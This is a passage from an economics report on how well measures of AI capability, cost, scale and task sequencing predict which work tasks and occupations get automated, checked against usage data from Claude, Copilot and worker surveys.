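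Human time is an uneven measure of task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

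Even for software tasks, length only partly explains which ones a model can do. METR ran GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, several times on each task that takes an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Because these tasks are similar in length, some other property must explain the difference.

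### Judgment tasks

Models may perform better on some tasks than others partly because the results are easier to check. METR's November update included work that calls for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit the verifier's law, under which models improve fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check.

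Part of the gap may come from the grading. In earlier work, METR found that AI agents performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. An agent can pass every test and still hand in work that a colleague would send back, so scores on checkable tasks overstate what models can do in practice. The survey by Mertens and colleagues suggests otherwise, since workers accepted 60 percent of the answers even though no program could have graded most of the tasks. But writing a 700-word answer when the request supplies all the facts probably takes less judgment than designing a useful experiment.

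METR does not expect its time horizons for software tasks to carry over to other work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to self-driving, computer use and other fields, and found similarly exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. METR's tasks also suit somebody new to a project. An employee who already knows the code would finish them sooner, so an eight-hour horizon represents less than eight hours of that employee's work.

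### Whole projects and workplace software

Two well-known tests from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Models beat human experts more than half the time in some occupations on GDPval's 1,320 tasks, according to *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026). AI agents could automate fewer than 3 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a set of complex projects that Mazeika and colleagues collected from freelancers.

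Somerstep and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to each team making up its own tasks. The amount of work in each task probably matters as well. A freelance project may need many different skills, which makes failure more likely under the bridging rule. Longer duration also predicts more failure, so comparing the results can't show which one is responsible. Both results come from 2025 models, and current ones would surely score higher.

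Late in 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores, met the standard it sets for its employees. The result comes from one small research organization with its own standards, but it shows that models can lead on benchmarks and still fall short on ordinary assignments.

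Somerstep and colleagues matched public chat records to O\*NET tasks to see where people use AI, picked nine occupations that came up often, and generated almost 5,000 workplace requests that required an agent to use software tools. The agent they tested, the open-weight Chinese model Kimi-k2.5, made about 60 percent of the required tool calls correctly. It scored 4.08 out of 5 for following the right sequence of steps and 3.7 for basing its claims on what the tools returned. Few attempts scored well on every measure. When a simulated user helped, the agent completed more of the workflow but made more mistakes in the details.

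The models mostly got the plan right but often got the details wrong. Frequency ordering would roughly predict this, because many texts describe how to handle a customer order and few describe the exact settings of one firm's software. But we would expect the same pattern in any long chain of exact steps. The result is also tentative, because Kimi-k2.5 wrote the requests and simulated the tools and the user, and a language model did the grading.

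### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI can observe its agents in real use, on work that its researchers need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates of how often agents finish such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
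|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

Success rates roughly doubled or better in seven months, and they were lower on longer tasks. The October figures imply a slope of about −1.5, steeper than METR's and more than five times as steep as in the survey by Mertens and colleagues. This slope is based on only two duration bands, but longer tasks do seem to be much harder in technical work where the agent has to navigate a large codebase on its own.

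The type of task made an even larger difference. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs models for users. At the same slope, duration alone would explain this gap only if the coding tasks took about 40 times as long. The ranking also conflicts with a simple reading of the verifier's law, since software can test whether code works and how fast it runs, while a problem that a monitor misses may become apparent only much later.

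Ranking tasks by skill frequency could place work on OpenAI's serving code either early or late in the order of automation. Public text contains an enormous amount of code, but little of it does what the serving code has to do at OpenAI's scale.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to argue that METR-style charts greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, METR-style time horizons are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimated the METR figures from general benchmark scores and some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible. But the direction of the gap is consistent with METR's own warning that its tasks are much cleaner than real work.

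OpenAI cautions that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in what its researchers delegate. Delegation choices may also affect the differences between types of task. For example, researchers may trust agents to watch every routine training run but give them serving code only when the problem is hard. Success rates would then differ even if the agents were equally good at both.

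## Cost, scale and linked tasks: from capability to automation

In the accounts office example, clerks kept settling disputes only because the software cost more per dispute. Real firms also pay to adapt an AI system to their work, check what it produces, and reorganize the tasks around it. These costs vary by task, so firms may automate tasks in a different order from the one in which AI becomes able to do them.

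### Spreading a fixed cost

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a small bakery that could use cameras and software to inspect its ingredients. Checking food quality is about 6 percent of a baker's work, so if the bakery has five bakers who each cost 48,000 dollars a year, inspection costs it about 14,000 dollars a year. The software would cost far more. An industrial bakery might still find it cheap, because it could spread the cost over many more bakers.

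If a system costs $F$ a year to build and maintain, and each unit of work costs $w$ by hand and $m$ by machine, automation pays once the amount of work exceeds

$$Y^* = \frac{F}{w-m}$$

Suppose a bakery's inspection system costs 60,000 dollars a year, plus 480 dollars for each baker whose inspections it takes over. Inspecting by hand costs 2,880 dollars per baker, so the system saves 2,400 dollars per baker and breaks even at 25 bakers. Brookings calls this break-even size the minimum viable scale. A bakery with 5 bakers would lose 48,000 dollars a year by using the system, and one with 100 would save 180,000.

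*Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) estimated the costs of automating tasks with computer vision, AI that interprets images. According to Brookings, only 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks went to work that was cost-effective to automate. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) built fixed costs into a model of the economy. They measured by experiment how much data and computation it takes to adapt a vision model to a task, and set the economic model's other values to match US data from 2023. If computing prices keep falling as they have, they project that 23 percent of firms will have automated vision tasks by 2035. These firms would employ 60 percent of workers, though most of those workers' tasks would not be automated. About 63 percent of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage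 over people comes from scale, meaning whether there is enough of the task to justify the fixed cost.

These figures are sensitive to modeling choices. The March 2026 draft of *AI and Scale* put scale's share at about three quarters. It also projected that automating vision tasks would raise output by about 7 percent by 2075, while an OxTalks abstract for a talk on the same research gave 18 percent.

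Data on AI use support the basic prediction that large firms automate first. Brookings cites a survey in which fewer than 6 percent of firms used AI, but those firms had 18 percent of employment. More recently, about 30 percent of US businesses with more than 250 employees reported using AI, a much higher share than among businesses overall, according to *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, a Federal Reserve (2026) speech reprinted in World Commerce Review. However, large firms also have more engineers and more kinds of work to try AI on, so fixed costs may not be the only reason they use AI more.

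Scale and skill frequency often predict the same order of automation. Few people write letters about one town's bylaws, so there is little text to learn from and little labor to save. Bookkeeping employs many people, but most of its records are in private files, so scale would put it early and scarce training text would put it late.

Fixed costs probably matter less for language models, since developers sell the same model to all their customers. A firm still has to connect the model to its records and test it, but it doesn't have to train one. Brookings estimates that if providers sold vision systems to whole industries at competitive prices, it would be worth automating tasks that account for up to 88 percent of the pay for vision work.

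### The last points of accuracy

A system that matches an experienced worker may cost many times more than one that is right nine times in ten. To measure this, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, adapted a vision model to sort images in 80 settings, varying the number of categories, the amount of data, the length of training and the size of the model. According to the curve they fitted, a small system that sorts images into two categories can save 80.4 percent of the labor. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and 20 times the parameters can save 91.1 percent. The additional 11 points therefore take about 100 times as much training computation.

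To convert accuracy into labor saved, Li and colleagues use

$$r = \frac{H_{\text{task}} - H_{\text{AI}}}{H_{\text{task}} - H_{\text{req}}}$$

Here $H_{\text{task}}$ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, $H_{\text{AI}}$ is what remains after the AI's answer, and $H_{\text{req}}$ is what remains after a typical worker's answer. For two equally likely categories, $H_{\text{task}}$ is about 0.69. If 0.05 remains after the worker's answer and 0.15 after the AI's, the AI saves 84 percent of the labor.

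This formula assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to remove. Psychologists have found this relationship in the time people take to choose between options, but it may not hold when a person finishes work that AI has started. A radiologist who still has to open and read every scan may save little time, however confident the AI is.

A firm in this model improves its system until the next gain in accuracy would cost more than it saves in wages, and people do the rest. Li and colleagues call this partial automation. If every firm had to build its own systems, they would partly automate work that accounts for 8.4 percent of vision-task pay, fully automate 2.4 percent, and leave the rest to people. But if the whole economy shared each system, full automation would cover 95.8 percent and partial automation only 3.8 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that partial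 automation is often the best long-run outcome, but their numbers support this only where firms can't share the cost of a system.

The number of categories a system must distinguish also affects which tasks are automated first. If firms in each industry shared their systems, vision AI would take over about 24 percent of airport security screeners' working time, which is nearly all of their vision work. Vision tasks fill 13 percent of zoologists' time, but AI would take over only 6 percent, because identifying an animal can mean choosing among about 260 categories. The cost curve comes from experiments, but these shares are calculations of what would be profitable and do not show what firms have done.

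### Tasks that take the most labor

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, needed to know which tasks machines had taken over in the past in order to estimate how much automation contributed to economic growth. They had no direct data on this, so they assumed that firms automate the tasks with high labor costs first, at least on average. In their notation,

$$L_{\bar\beta} \ge \frac{L}{1-\beta}$$

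where $\beta$ is the share of tasks that machines already do, $L$ is the total labor spent on the others, and $L_{\bar\beta}$ is the average labor spent on the tasks now being automated. The right-hand side is the average for all the tasks that people still do.

Suppose the accounts office handles 1,000 invoices and 50 disputes a week. At 20 invoices or 5 disputes an hour, its clerks spend 50 hours on invoices and 10 on disputes. Automating invoices first fits the assumption, even though each dispute takes four times as long as an invoice.

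Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing, but not at long calculations. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the tasks people find hard use more labor because people do them slowly, and machines have the largest advantage in these tasks. Fixed costs give firms another reason to follow this order, since the cost of a system is easier to recover when the wage bill is larger.

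One objection is that a task can be easy for people and still take a great deal of labor because the economy needs so much of it, as with cleaning and driving. Jones and Tonetti allow for such differences. If how much the economy needs a task is unrelated to how good people are at it, the assumption still holds, but less strongly. They have not tested this and suggest that later research could. Their estimate that machines have improved at least 6.2 percentage points a year faster than people depends on the assumption and on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks were automated in each period.

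### Chains of adjacent steps

The analysis so far has treated each task's costs and benefits separately. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), the cost of automating a task also depends on the tasks before and after it. They model work as a sequence of steps, each about the size of an O\*NET task. A worker can do a step by hand or have AI attempt it, checking each attempt until one is right. AI can also do a chain of adjacent steps, with one check at the end. They count a step as automated only if no person checks its result.

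If checking the last step takes $t$ minutes and AI succeeds at step $i$ with probability $q_i$, the expected time for a chain is

$$\frac{t}{\prod_i q_i}$$

The table applies their example to an imaginary bookkeeper. The last column is the expected time if AI does the step alone and the bookkeeper checks it.

| Step | By hand (minutes) | One AI attempt and check (minutes) | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI (minutes) |
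|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match receipts to the bank statement | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Classify unusual payments | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Write the monthly summary | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If we consider each step separately, the bookkeeper should do the first two and leave the summary to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. But suppose AI does all three steps and the bookkeeper checks only the summary. An attempt succeeds 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26 percent of the time, so the job takes about 3.9 attempts at 4 minutes each, or 15.6 minutes. Having AI classify the payments is therefore faster, even though it does this badly, because the step lies between two that it does well. Under the rule that a task's rarest skill decides when AI can do it, this step would have delayed automation of the whole job.

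The example makes two generous assumptions. The first is that repeated attempts are independent, although a model that misclassifies a payment once may well do so again. The second is that checking the summary reveals a mistake in any earlier step and takes no longer than if AI had written only the summary. Demirer and colleagues argue that chains can still be worthwhile even if longer ones take somewhat longer to check. With these numbers, the chain is faster than the 35.4-minute arrangement as long as each check takes less than about nine minutes.

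The order of the steps also matters. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm uses no AI. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, one check covers both, so the firm gives them to AI. Two jobs with the same exposure score could therefore be automated at different times.

In the model, steady improvement in AI capability can produce sudden changes in automation. Better AI may change little until a longer chain of steps becomes worthwhile, and then firms may reassign several steps at once.

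Demirer and colleagues compared their predictions with data on which O\*NET tasks people use Claude for, and with human ratings of exposure. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model order them, and also used business processes that practitioners had documented in sequence. Steps done with AI were adjacent more often than expected by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do the step in workflows where it also did the neighboring steps. Workflows whose exposed steps were scattered used AI for fewer of those steps, which may explain part of the gap between exposure and use. These patterns fit the theory but don't prove it, since someone who already has a chatbot open for one step may use it for the next out of convenience.

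### When one task still needs a person

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, examine what happens to a worker's other tasks when a machine takes over some of them. They multiply the quality of all the tasks in a job to get its output, so one badly done task spoils the rest. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The economics newsletter post by aleximas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the model's setup. If a worker has $h$ hours for $n$ tasks and produces quality $a$ per hour, and machines of quality $\theta$ do $k$ of the tasks, output is

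$$Y_k = \theta^k\left(\frac{a\,h}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

Suppose a job has three tasks, the worker has six hours, and $a$ is 0.5. Without machines, the worker spends two hours on each task, and each task has a quality of 1.

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output if machine quality is 1 | Output if machine quality is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.38 |
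| 2 | 6 | 3 | 6.75 |
| 3 | – | 1 | 3.38 |

If the machine is only as good as the worker was at the start, automating two of the three tasks triples output because the worker can spend the whole day on the third. Automating the third task as well would cut output back to 1. The firm would do so only if the wage it saved exceeded the value of the lost output plus the cost of the extra machine. The last task limits the others, which is also why the worker becomes more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks as if they were independent, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

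Firms may also automate several tasks together. If machines of quality 1.5 each cost 2.6 units of output to rent, automating one task leaves 0.78 units after rent, less than the 1 unit produced without machines, but automating two leaves 1.55. A forecaster who looked at each task separately would expect no automation.

The post argues that firms try hardest to automate jobs with few tasks left to automate, because automating the last one saves the whole wage. Long-haul truck drivers would then be at greater risk than management consultants, although consultants have higher exposure scores. This argument is compatible with the O-ring model if the wage is high relative to the value the worker adds, but neither predicts when a job will be automated.

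People may also keep doing a task that AI can do because doing it helps them with other tasks. An auditor who reads the ledgers may ask the client better questions. In the theoretical paper *Workflows and Automation*, automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little output because workers keep doing some of them for practice, while automating the rest adds more.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a third of an economy's output, the remaining tasks would limit the rise in total output to 50 percent, assuming that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The O-ring results are theoretical, and the numbers in the table only illustrate the theory. How much the remaining tasks limit output in real jobs is still unknown.

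### Cheaper AI, checking and legal sign-off

Brookings describes AI computing costs as falling extremely rapidly. It argues that most progress in AI amounts to a fall in cost, because a developer could already reach almost any level of performance by spending enough. But it estimates that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of vision work worth automating to rise linearly, so even a very fast fall in costs may produce only steady automation.

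In the bakery example, cutting the running cost tenfold lowers the break-even point only from 25 bakers to 22, while cutting the fixed cost tenfold lowers it to 3, so even the small bakery would automate. Cheaper computing reduces the cost of running a system and part of the cost of building it, but Brookings warns that data and staff may get cheaper more slowly. General models that need little adaptation could therefore speed up automation more than a lower price per use would.

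Cheaper AI would not help the bookkeeper either, because Demirer and colleagues already assume that AI is free to use. More reliable AI would help, because using it takes only the worker's time, mainly for checking. Both points would also hold for any work that takes a person longer to check than it takes AI to produce, such as a retirement plan.

Legal requirements can have a similar effect. Suppose a rule required a licensed person to classify the unusual payments by hand, so that AI could no longer do the three steps as one chain. Matching the receipts takes 26.3 minutes with AI and a check but 25 by hand, so the bookkeeper would do that by hand too, and the total would go back to 35.4 minutes. The rule would cover a six-minute step but leave 31 minutes of work to a person. If it required only that a person check the classification, AI could do the first two steps before the check and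 the summary after it, for a total of 16.7 minutes.

Li and colleagues' cost function covers engineers, data, training and running the system, but not licensing or liability. Such estimates could therefore place regulated work too early in the order of automation.

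## Did past forecasts identify the tasks AI is now used for?

Some AI companies now publish summaries of what people ask their systems to do, which researchers can compare with forecasts. If people regularly ask AI to do a task, a forecast that AI couldn't do it was probably wrong. Low use doesn't show that a forecast of feasibility was wrong, because firms may leave a feasible task to people for reasons of scale, checking or law.

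### From conversations to tasks

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, matched a million Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to O\*NET tasks. Because O\*NET lists so many tasks, they arranged them in a tree and had Claude work down the branches to the task that best fitted each conversation. They counted a task as used if it came up in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

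Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 37.2 percent of the conversations, followed by tasks from the arts, design, entertainment, sports and media at 10.3 percent. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 percent of occupations, and for at least three quarters in only 4 percent. Physical therapy just reached a quarter, with people using Claude for research and patient education but not for hands-on treatment.

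Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied US conversations from 2024 with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, another chatbot. They matched each conversation to any number of O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities instead of to a single task. They also classified the user's goal separately from what the AI did. If someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user's goal is to repair equipment, while the AI's activity is to explain something. In 40 percent of conversations, none of the activities in the user's goal matched those the AI performed.

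They then scored each occupation $i$, once for user goals and once for AI actions, and averaged the two:

$$a_i = \sum_j \mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005]\; c_j\, s_j\, w_{ij}$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of use that goes to activity $j$, and the bracket equals 1 if that share is at least 0.05 percent and 0 otherwise. The completion rate $c_j$ is the share of conversations in which the AI did what the user asked, $s_j$ is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and $w_{ij}$ is the activity's importance in the occupation. An activity above the threshold with a completion rate of 0.8, an $s_j$ of 0.5 and a weight of 0.2 adds 0.08. Use counts only as a pass or a fail, so an activity that is very popular with Copilot's users doesn't dominate the scores.

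These scores had a correlation of 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, although Tomlinson and colleagues think the earlier scores were too low for some jobs, such as proofreaders and software developers. The matching is uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the language model's labels and people's was about 0.40, and agreement among people was only 0.51.

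### Whose conversations these are

People who ask Claude about an occupation's work don't necessarily have that occupation. Some nutrition questions come from dietitians, and others from people planning their own meals. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) linked the usage of about 9,700 people to their survey answers. Managers made up 23 percent of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions, probably because managers were asking for help with other things. Computing and mathematical workers made up about 30 percent of the respondents but only 4 percent of US employment.

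Much of this use isn't for work. In the same report, personal requests made up about 35 percent of chat conversations on weekdays and nearly half at weekends. Anthropic first sorted conversations into work, personal use and coursework in its January 2026 report, so earlier figures mix the three.

How accurate a forecast looks also depends on which company's usage data it is checked against. Tomlinson and colleagues note that people use ChatGPT more for writing and Claude more for coding and mathematics. A forecast that ranked programming first would look more accurate against Claude's records than against ChatGPT's.

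People can also use AI for a task without automating it. Handa and colleagues classified 43 percent of conversations as automation and 57 percent as augmentation, which included learning something from Claude, but they could not see what people did with the answers. How much people delegate depends on the product. According to Anthropic's June report, the typical chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical session in Claude Code, its tool for longer agent work, has one human prompt. Chat logs alone would therefore understate how much writing people delegate.

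### Observed exposure

In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic combined usage records with a forecast to measure what they call observed exposure. They started with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible for a language model. A task counts as covered if the records show enough work-related use of Claude for it. Fully automated use, including requests sent by firms' own software, gets full weight, and use that augments a person's work gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

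The data entry keyer from the earlier example spends 70 percent of the day entering data and 10 percent correcting errors. If firms have automated the data entry and keyers use Claude to help correct errors, the score is 0.70 + 0.05, or 75 percent. The published figure for data entry keyers is 67 percent, the third highest, after computer programmers at 75 percent and customer service representatives. The 2023 rubric gave entering data from scanned forms only half credit, but firms now automate much of it. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, are in occupations with no coverage.

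According to Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, 94 percent of the work in computing and mathematical jobs is within a language model's reach, but observed exposure was only 33 percent. Part of this gap arises because observed exposure counts augmentation at half weight, so people could be using Claude for anywhere from 33 to 66 percent of computing work. Much of the remaining gap may be work that people do with other companies' models. Some of it is work that AI could speed up but that people don't use it for, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* lists limited access, the cost of integration and low demand as possible reasons. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of Claude doing it.

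The gap can't show whether the forecast missed tasks that AI can do, because a task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as infeasible never counts as covered, however often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) therefore argues that a score built partly from theoretical exposure is not independent evidence of adoption.

In Anthropic's June survey, people estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. The respondents were frequent Claude users, so their estimates may be too high for most workers, but they suggest the usage records miss some of what AI can do.

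### How demanding the 97 percent test is

Massenkoff and McCrory also report that Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97 percent of the tasks observed in Claude's records as feasible. However, Massenkoff and McCrory's chart shows shares of usage, not tasks, so a few popular coding tasks may account for much of the 97 percent.

A forecast that rated every task feasible would have scored 100 percent on this test, so the result means little unless we also know what share of all tasks was rated feasible. The table compares the two shares.

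| Rating by Eloundou and colleagues | Share of O\*NET tasks (%) | Share of Claude use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the model alone could halve the time | 14 | 68 |
| 0.5: it would need additional software or image capabilities | 41 | 29 |
| 0: it could not halve the time | 45 | 3 |

About 55 percent of tasks were rated feasible, so if people had used Claude equally for all tasks, those tasks would have made up about 55 percent of use instead of 97. The forecast clearly did better than chance, but many of the tasks rated 0 are physical, so simply predicting that people would use a chatbot for desk work would also have done well on this test.

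The difference between the top two rows is more informative, because both consist mostly of desk work. The average task rated 1 got about seven times as much use as the average task rated 0.5. This supports the prediction that AI would take on tasks a model can do alone before tasks that need new software. But the gap is partly a result of where the data came from, since people can't easily use a chat window for a task that requires a connection to their firm's database. The numbers are also approximate, because Eloundou and colleagues published both human and GPT-4 ratings, and the table's shares of tasks are based on GPT-4's.

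### Which scores track adoption

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking workers whether they use AI. Dominski and colleagues compared exposure scores with a US survey conducted between August 2025 and May 2026. In the 141 occupations with enough respondents, an average of 45 percent of workers used generative AI at work. The table shows how closely each score followed the share of workers using it in each occupation.

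| Score | Correlation with adoption |
|---|---|
| Machine learning before generative AI | −0.01 |
| Chatbots | 0.40 |
| Reasoning models | 0.57 |
| Agents | 0.57 |
| Increase from machine learning to agents | 0.71 |
| Increase from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 |
| Eloundou and colleagues (upper limit) | 0.73 |
| Felten and colleagues (2023, language modeling) | 0.70 |

Exposure to earlier machine learning is unrelated to who uses generative AI. Dominski and colleagues argue that increases in exposure are better predictors than levels because a level also reflects lasting features of the work, such as how digital it is, and subtracting one stage's level from another's removes them.

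Only the last two rows are forecasts. Dominski and colleagues had recent language models rate all four stages in hindsight, and those models may have learned from their training text which jobs had taken up AI. The Eloundou and Felten scores, which date from 2023, at least two years before the survey, explain about half of the variation in adoption. That is a good result for a forecast. But the survey asked only whether people use AI at all, so it can test forecasts of which occupations would use AI, not which tasks they would use it for.

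AI use in individual occupations can differ greatly from what their exposure scores suggest. Exposure had risen by about 9 points in a group of food preparation jobs that includes dining room attendants and by about 56 points for web developers, yet 35 percent of workers in the first group used generative AI, compared with 43 percent in the second. Some of these figures may be based on as few as 20 respondents.

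Exposure scores do worse at predicting how much people use AI. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage*, compared seven measures with Claude use in 586 occupations. The rank correlations were between 0.49 and 0.64, but the ordinary correlations were only 0.22 to 0.36, so no measure explained more than about 13 percent of the variation in use. Much of the gap between the two kinds of correlation arises because use is concentrated in a few occupations. Programmers and software developers alone accounted for more than 13 percent of it. The score that Tomlinson and colleagues built from Copilot conversations had the lowest rank correlation, below the scores based on experts' and models' judgments.

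Adhikari found much less Claude use than expected in clerical jobs, including data entry, and attributes this to rigid software and compliance rules, but tested neither explanation. Massenkoff and McCrory, using later data, rank data entry keyers near the top by how much of the job's work Claude covers. The two results are compatible because Adhikari measured each occupation's share of all Claude use, in data released in March 2025. Claude can cover most of the work in a small occupation that still accounts for little of its total use.

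*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses 2024 interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Asked about ChatGPT and similar tools, 12 percent said they used them at work. The paper divides workers into fifths by an exposure index based on Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. As forecast, use rose with exposure, from 1.5 percent in the least exposed fifth to nearly 25 percent in the most exposed, though most workers even in that top fifth did not report using the tools.

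A one standard deviation rise in exposure was associated with a 10.1-point rise in use. The increase fell to 4.9 points when Henseke compared workers with similar education, computer use, workplaces and industries, so about half of the link reflects who holds exposed jobs and where they work. Even people in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI in Romania and Portugal. The link was stronger in countries where more people use a computer for most of the day. The exposure scores could not have predicted these differences between countries because each occupation had the same score in every country.

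Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, averaged occupations' exposure scores for each of 141 countries and found that the averages predicted national usage figures from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The averages run from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, and a country scoring 0.10 higher had about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. But the share of workers in white-collar jobs explains 91 percent of the variation in these averages, so it might have been about as accurate to forecast simply that countries with more office work would use more AI.

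### What forecasts before 2022 missed

Frey and Osborne expected machines to take over transport, factory and office support work first and the arts among the last, because they thought creative intelligence would hold automation back. In records of Claude use, tasks from the arts and media ranked second, after computing. In the Copilot data, media and communication workers had the highest average score of any occupational group, at 0.38.

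This evidence against the creative bottleneck is weaker than it looks. Handa and colleagues think the arts figure reflects how often people use Claude for marketing, writing and other content. In Anthropic's June data, more than 80 percent of the conversations that produced creative writing were personal, with fan fiction and poetry among the most common kinds, and 13 percent were for work. For marketing content, 80 percent were for work. So Frey and Osborne were wrong about commercial writing, but we can't tell from chat records whether AI can take over the original work that novelists and artists are paid for.

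These records also cannot test the prediction that transport and factory work would be automated early, because a chatbot's logs don't record the use of driverless trucks. The prediction about office support has held up better, since Claude now covers much of data entry and customer service.

As another check, Lee and colleagues compared the jobs that Frey and Osborne had rated as high risk with the half of occupations whose tasks best match the instructions people publish on GitHub for AI agents. They divided the number of occupations in both groups by the number in either and got 0.33. Two unrelated halves of a list would give the same figure, because they would share a quarter of all occupations and together include three quarters. The old ranking therefore predicts where people build agents about as well as chance, though Lee and colleagues read the result as a sign that the groups are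 largely distinct. Technical writers and statistical assistants (high risk) match many agent instructions, but so do management analysts (low risk). Tire builders (high risk) and oral surgeons (low risk) both match few.

Lee and colleagues also found that the match rises with pay in most occupations but falls with pay in those requiring a master's degree or more, even after accounting for Eloundou and colleagues' scores. The higher-paid work in these occupations may be hard to specify in advance, or professionals may be choosing not to hand it over. We can't tell which from the data, and a published instruction file doesn't show that anyone in the occupation uses it.

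At least one forecast from before ChatGPT did reasonably well. Felten and colleagues' 2021 scores, which linked areas of AI progress to human abilities, had a rank correlation of 0.56 with Claude use in Adhikari's comparison. Eloundou and colleagues' scores, made two years later specifically for language models, correlated at 0.59 or 0.60. Felten and colleagues' method favored jobs that depend on reading, writing and reasoning, so it didn't need to foresee chatbots. Their scores also closely follow how much cognitive ability a job requires, so they may have done well more because AI turned out to suit that kind of work than because of the method.

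Ordering tasks by skill frequency would probably have put programming and everyday writing early as well, since public text contains a lot of both. But nobody had published such an ordering that could now be scored against usage data. Programming work is also easy to check and to bring to a chatbot, so its lead in the usage data isn't evidence for skill frequency over these other explanations.

### Expert surveys with dates

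Epoch AI describes two surveys of AI researchers that are now old enough to compare with events. The 2022 forecasts were that AI would be able to do every task of truck drivers and retail salespeople by about 2032. Usage records so far give some support to the forecast for salespeople. Retail sales workers score 0.30 in the Copilot data, about the same as computing occupations, while motor vehicle operators score 0.13. But a chatbot can answer a customer's questions without being able to stock shelves, so a high score doesn't show that AI can do every task in the job.

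Respondents also named the jobs they expected AI to take over last, including nurses, therapists, politicians, chief executives, philosophers and AI researchers. The prediction about AI researchers looks least likely to hold, since OpenAI estimates that its agents already finish nearly half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so the prediction about philosophers looks better supported for now.

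The typical answer in the 2018 survey was that AI would be able to do about 60 percent of tasks by 2028. The survey didn't define "automatable", and individual answers varied so widely that almost any outcome will match somebody's forecast. For a rough comparison with the typical answer, Dominski and colleagues rated 8 percent of tasks at least 50 out of 100 for chatbots and 41 percent for agents. If a score of 50 meant that AI could do the task, the surveyed researchers overestimated the AI of 2018, which they thought could already do about 20 percent of tasks, but their figure for 2028 would be within reach. However, a task can score 50 mainly because AI saves a person time, so the share that AI could do alone is probably lower than 41 percent.

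## Did past forecasts identify the jobs that changed?

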